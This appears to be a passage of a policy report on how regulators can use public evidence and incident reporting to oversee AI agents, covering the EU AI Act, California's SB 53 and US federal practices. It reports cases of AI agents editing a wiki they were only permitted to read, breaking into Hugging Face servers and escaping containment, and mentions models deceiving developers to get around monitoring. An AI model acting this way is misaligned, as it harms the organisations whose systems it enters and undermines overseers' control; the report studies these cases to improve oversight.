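The scale also doesn't account for the number of agent sessions. With billions of sessions, somebody will almost certainly report an isolated incident in real use, so the level may never fall below 2, however safe each session becomes. The level can also rise because companies search their logs more thoroughly. Incident rates per session would help, as would testing whether independent analysts assign the same level to the same evidence.

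Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Control could fail in a way that nobody foresaw, and by Level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere and acting too fast for people to intervene. The scale also covers only loss of control, so a rise in fuel prices caused by algorithms working as intended, or the slow decline of local newspapers, could still be rated Level 0.

Unlike the NRC's thresholds, the levels don't correspond to probabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority, but a move from Level 2 to Level 3 doesn't show whether the chance of that outcome is above or below 5%.

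## How regulators can use public evidence

On 4 September 2026 four researchers published evidence that AI agents had taken over part of DseWiki, a small German website that software developers edit together. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to store results and leave hints for one another. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, the agents had permission to read the site but not to edit it. Three days after the researchers published their evidence, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI.

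The Commission didn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the publication prompted the report. Either way, the research was useful to the Commission because the agents left their edits on someone else's server, so officials could compare the researchers' counts with OpenAI's own account and ask about any differences. How a regulator can use such evidence depends on who may submit it and how strong it must be before the law allows the next step.

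### From report to restriction in EU law

The EU AI Act sets out separate procedures for companies, complainants, scientists and the Commission:

| Article | Who acts | What the article provides |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | They must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days |
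| 85 | Any person or organisation | They may complain to a national authority that someone has broken the Act |
| 89 | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | They may complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act |
| 90 | The scientific panel | It may alert the AI Office to a systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission | It may request documents and information from the developer |
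| 92 | The Commission | It may evaluate the model |
| 93 | The Commission | It may request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets a reporting deadline of ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

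Article 73 will probably produce few reports for now, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the Commission's guidelines on the article to take effect in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version. They criticised the draft for giving users, researchers and civil society groups no structured way to report incidents.

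Article 85 only partly fills that gap, because a complaint must allege that someone has broken the Act. A nurse who notices that a triage system keeps underrating one group of patients may have good evidence of harm without knowing whether anyone has broken a rule. Only companies that build on a model can use Article 89, so it doesn't help a university researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a model.

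That researcher has an indirect route through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to look for serious incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, as well as through their own monitoring. A signatory therefore can't easily excuse missing an incident that was already in a public database.

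### The scientific panel's alerts

The scientific panel is the most direct route for public evidence about general-purpose models to reach regulators. Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the panel issue a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions to be classified as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative. It could therefore cite academic tests, incident databases or social media posts.

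"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the panel also has to identify a specific danger. A doubling in posts about misbehaving agents would probably not be enough, but repeated tests might be if they showed that a named model can break into a type of server that many European hospitals use.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the panel's procedures. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. A member's request for information from a developer needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse it. Any three members can request a public hearing to gather evidence, which the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise. After an alert, the Commission may investigate but doesn't have to.

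Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. But the Commission appointed the experts only in June 2026, so the panel existed for about two months of that period.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. This is only weak evidence that no alert was issued, because the Commission can withhold the panel's opinions to protect confidential business information. The panel has contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic.

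The European Commission's list of panel members includes Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. His knowledge of the case should help the panel, but if the panel reaches the same conclusions as that investigation, it will not have confirmed them fully independently.

### The Hugging Face breach under different laws

GovAI points out that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, while California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

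The threshold is high because SB 53 defines such an incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

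| Rules | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disputed, though OpenAI reported it |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours | Due to take effect in early 2027 | Probably not |
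| US federal practices | Voluntary | Available since October 2026 | Probably, as a "control incident" |

Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California. The two states' shorter deadline will bring faster reports of the most severe incidents, but it won't affect breaches that developers don't have to report.

It is also unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta argue that it may not have been a serious incident, because it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

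A second dispute is over how the Act applies to testing. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports this, since it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise during a model's development. The companies could reply that a duty to assess risks doesn't make every failed test a reportable incident.

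### What notification told the Commission

An official says in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before they became public. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (November 2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that the Commission has received incident reports but no overall picture, and that it learned of some cases from the press. She adds that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

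The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August, when it sent developers questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that their replies arrived on 24 November.

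Fischer and Presta describe the Commission's action as an investigation, but in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission spokesperson says it has "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings to begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A database that records the requests as an investigation would make enforcement look further along than it is.

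### The federal process in the United States

No federal law clearly requires AI developers to report break-outs. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the government. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer says developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, investigate the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

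The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. An agent following malicious instructions that someone hid in a web page is not a control incident, because an outsider directed the agent. Two break-ins with identical effects could therefore end up in different sets of records. Anyone counting them will have to combine both sets to learn how often agents break into other people's systems, and separate the sets to learn how often agents do so without being instructed to.

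### Matching the response to the evidence

When public evidence suggests a danger, a regulator can watch for more, ask the company, inspect the model or restrict its use. A simple rule compares the probability that the danger is real with the cost of acting:

**act if probability > cost of the step ÷ harm it would prevent if the danger is real**

Weak public evidence can be enough to justify an information request but not the withdrawal of a model. Suppose a request would take €100,000 of staff time and prevent €10 million of harm if the danger is real. The request is worth sending if the probability that the danger is real is above 1%. If withdrawing the model would cost €500 million and prevent €1 billion of harm, that probability would have to be above 50%.

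The Act has a similar progression. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk to issue an alert, whereas under Article 93 the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The table suggests what evidence would suit each step:

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Reports that would look much the same if the danger had not grown | The rise in posts about misbehaving agents in July 2026 |
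| Ask | A credible case with records that the company can confirm or dispute | The edits to DseWiki |
| Inspect | Answers that conflict with outside records, or a confirmed case with a disputed cause | The Hugging Face breach |
| Restrict | Direct evidence of a serious danger that continues and that milder measures would not remove | Another break-in by the same route after the developer says it has fixed the fault |

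A regulator monitoring public incident reports should do more than collect headlines. It could define in writing what counts as an incident, check a random sample of the reports, and arrange to receive figures on how much AI systems are used, so that it can interpret the next increase in reports.

When a regulator asks a company for information about incidents, it should also ask for the total number of test runs. The Commission's published summary of its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic mentions the number of incidents but not the number of runs, which is needed to compare the two companies' rates. The regulator should also ask how many runs each company searched and what share of known break-ins its search method detects. For harm to consumers, it could ask for customer support complaints, since Anderson found that sellers hear from far more fraud victims than public authorities do.

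Companies have a strong incentive to reply to regulators' requests. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web explains that the EU can fine a company for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if it has broken no other rule. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An inspection can help establish why a model misbehaved, which public evidence rarely does. Under Article 92, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Its *Call for participants*, from November 2026, asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, in which evaluators would presumably work inside the company. If these evaluators had access to earlier versions of the model, they could test whether a particular round of training made break-ins more likely.

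The rule for acting is hard to apply when the possible harm is catastrophic. If withdrawing the model might prevent €50 billion of harm, the probability needed to justify withdrawal falls from 50% to 1%. A regulator who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% would withdraw the model, while one who puts it at 0.5% would not. A few years of incident records can't show which estimate is right.

A cheaper restriction can make this disagreement less important. Suppose cutting off internet access during the model's cybersecurity tests would cost €5 million and prevent the same €50 billion of harm. It would be worth its cost if the probability of that harm were above 0.01%, so both people should support it. But it would not help if the danger comes from customers' agents, which would keep their access.

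Public evidence alone can occasionally justify a restriction, if outsiders can measure the harm directly, as they did with a random sample of Grok's images. Outsiders can measure much less when break-ins happen during private tests.

### Choosing a design for incident reporting

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and identified seven choices that define a reporting system. The table shows these choices for the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models and for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets US aviation workers report problems to NASA.

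| Design choice | EU duty under Article 55 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Developers to their regulator | Aviation workers to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines |
| Type of incident | Safety, security and rights | Mainly safety |
| How far the danger must have developed | Serious harm | Near misses count |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
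| Anonymity | The regulator knows who reported | NASA can guarantee anonymity |
| What happens next | Questions, evaluations and possible fines | NASA shares safety lessons |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because these goals tend to require opposite designs. An engineer is unlikely to report her own mistake to an agency that might fine her employer for it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems. For AI, one system could require companies to report serious incidents to a regulator, and another could let their staff report near misses confidentially to a body with no power to punish anyone.

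*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes requiring companies to report certain incidents while also accepting voluntary reports from professionals and the public. All reports would use a standard set of fields. CSET bases the proposal partly on health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate the most significant cases, like the boards that investigate transport accidents.

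GovAI focuses on advanced models and would require more of developers. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover the Hugging Face breach regardless of whether it caused injuries or involved the EU market. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, specify which data companies must keep, and make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. On DseWiki, for example, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but if they hadn't, the site's owner might not have known whom to contact.

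Even GovAI's proposal would leave out incidents that no frontier developer can see. Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, point to a University of Toronto experiment which found that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The developer of such a model might have no record of an attack. New York's law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it could also miss a small model that someone has connected to a payment system.

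Matias and Zhang would instead base the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, and they would collect reports from the whole supply chain. This approach better matches the harm an agent can do but is harder to administer. A regulator can find a few large developers from their spending on computers, but thousands of businesses might give an agent access to their accounts. As a compromise, regulators could require detailed reports from large developers and a short form from everyone else, or a longer form if the agent controls money, medical care or infrastructure.

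The designs also differ in how well they would detect harm from several systems at once. A short form that asks for the model, its version and every other AI system involved would let a regulator find a shared cause across companies. Without those fields, the regulator could miss the connection even after receiving hundreds of accurate reports.

### Would publication deter companies from reporting?

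A company that expects every report to lead to headlines or a lawsuit has a reason to report less. Evidence from aviation partly supports this concern. Wei and Heim attribute much of the trust in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to NASA's independence from the regulator, its guarantee of anonymity and the legal protection for people who report.

Incident reporting systems don't always need secrecy to work. The US nuclear regulator publishes analyses that name the plant, and California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions or face penalties. Both systems are mandatory, so a company can't respond to bad publicity by opting out. But AI incidents are easier to hide than a damaged car, because the only record may be in the developer's logs. If regulators require developers to report incidents, they therefore also need to require them to keep the logs and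 undergo occasional outside checks.

Wildlife strikes are another useful comparison. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. People evidently do report to a regulator when the process is established and the event is rarely their fault. A developer whose agent has attacked another company is much more likely to be blamed, so it has more reason not to report.

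Protecting people from punishment doesn't guarantee that they will report incidents. Doctors who report a drug's side effect are not usually confessing to a mistake, yet most side effects never reach the official reporting systems. People also fail to report because they are busy, don't recognise the problem, or assume someone else has reported it.

GovAI recommends testing safe harbour arrangements, which would limit the penalties for companies that report early and candidly. This could raise the share of known incidents that companies report, but not the share they detect. Suppose a company detects 40% of its incidents and reports half of those, so the regulator learns of 20%. If a safe harbour leads the company to report 90% of the incidents it detects, the regulator will learn of 36%. If the company also improves its monitoring and detects 80%, the figure rises to 72%.

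A regulator can also publish some facts and keep others confidential. For a break-in, it could quickly release the date, the model and version, the type of organisation affected, the harm and the number of comparable test runs. Engineers' accounts and full transcripts could go to investigators in confidence, and a public summary of the causes could follow once the developer has fixed the fault. Wei and Heim warn that details of security weaknesses can help attackers, whereas people need information about safety hazards to learn from them. A public reference number for each incident would help database editors recognise later articles about the same event.

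California's yearly summary for its legislature will provide less than this. If it gives only a total, outsiders won't be able to match the incidents it counts to those in public databases, so they won't learn what share the databases miss.

### Would wider duties bury regulators in noise?

If companies had to report every near miss, regulators might receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. Screening can work, as it does in the nuclear industry, where NRC staff set most event reports aside and analyse the rest in detail. But there are far more AI agents than reactors, and nobody has a comparable model for ranking the agents' failures.

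The workload depends mostly on how many reports need detailed analysis. Suppose an AI regulator receives 10,000 near-miss reports a year and spends ten minutes screening each one. That takes about 1,700 hours, a year's work for roughly one full-time employee. If 2% of the reports need 20 hours of further work, the regulator needs two or three more people. If 20% do, it needs about 24 more.

Sensible reporting rules can keep the number of reports down. One report should cover all 3,103 agents on DseWiki and state how many there were, because separate reports would overwhelm the regulator without telling it anything new. Companies could also report minor near misses in a monthly batch and reserve the 72-hour deadline for cases where someone is in danger or an agent is still active on another organisation's systems.

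Duplicate reports from different organisations are more useful, as they were for wildlife strikes. If a developer and the organisation its AI system broke into both report the incident, the regulator can compare two sets of logs. It should count the two reports as one incident but keep both accounts.

Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for incident reports if a long list of them would make its own work look bad. They see this as a reason to let an agency without regulatory powers collect some of the reports, since a rising total would reflect less badly on it.
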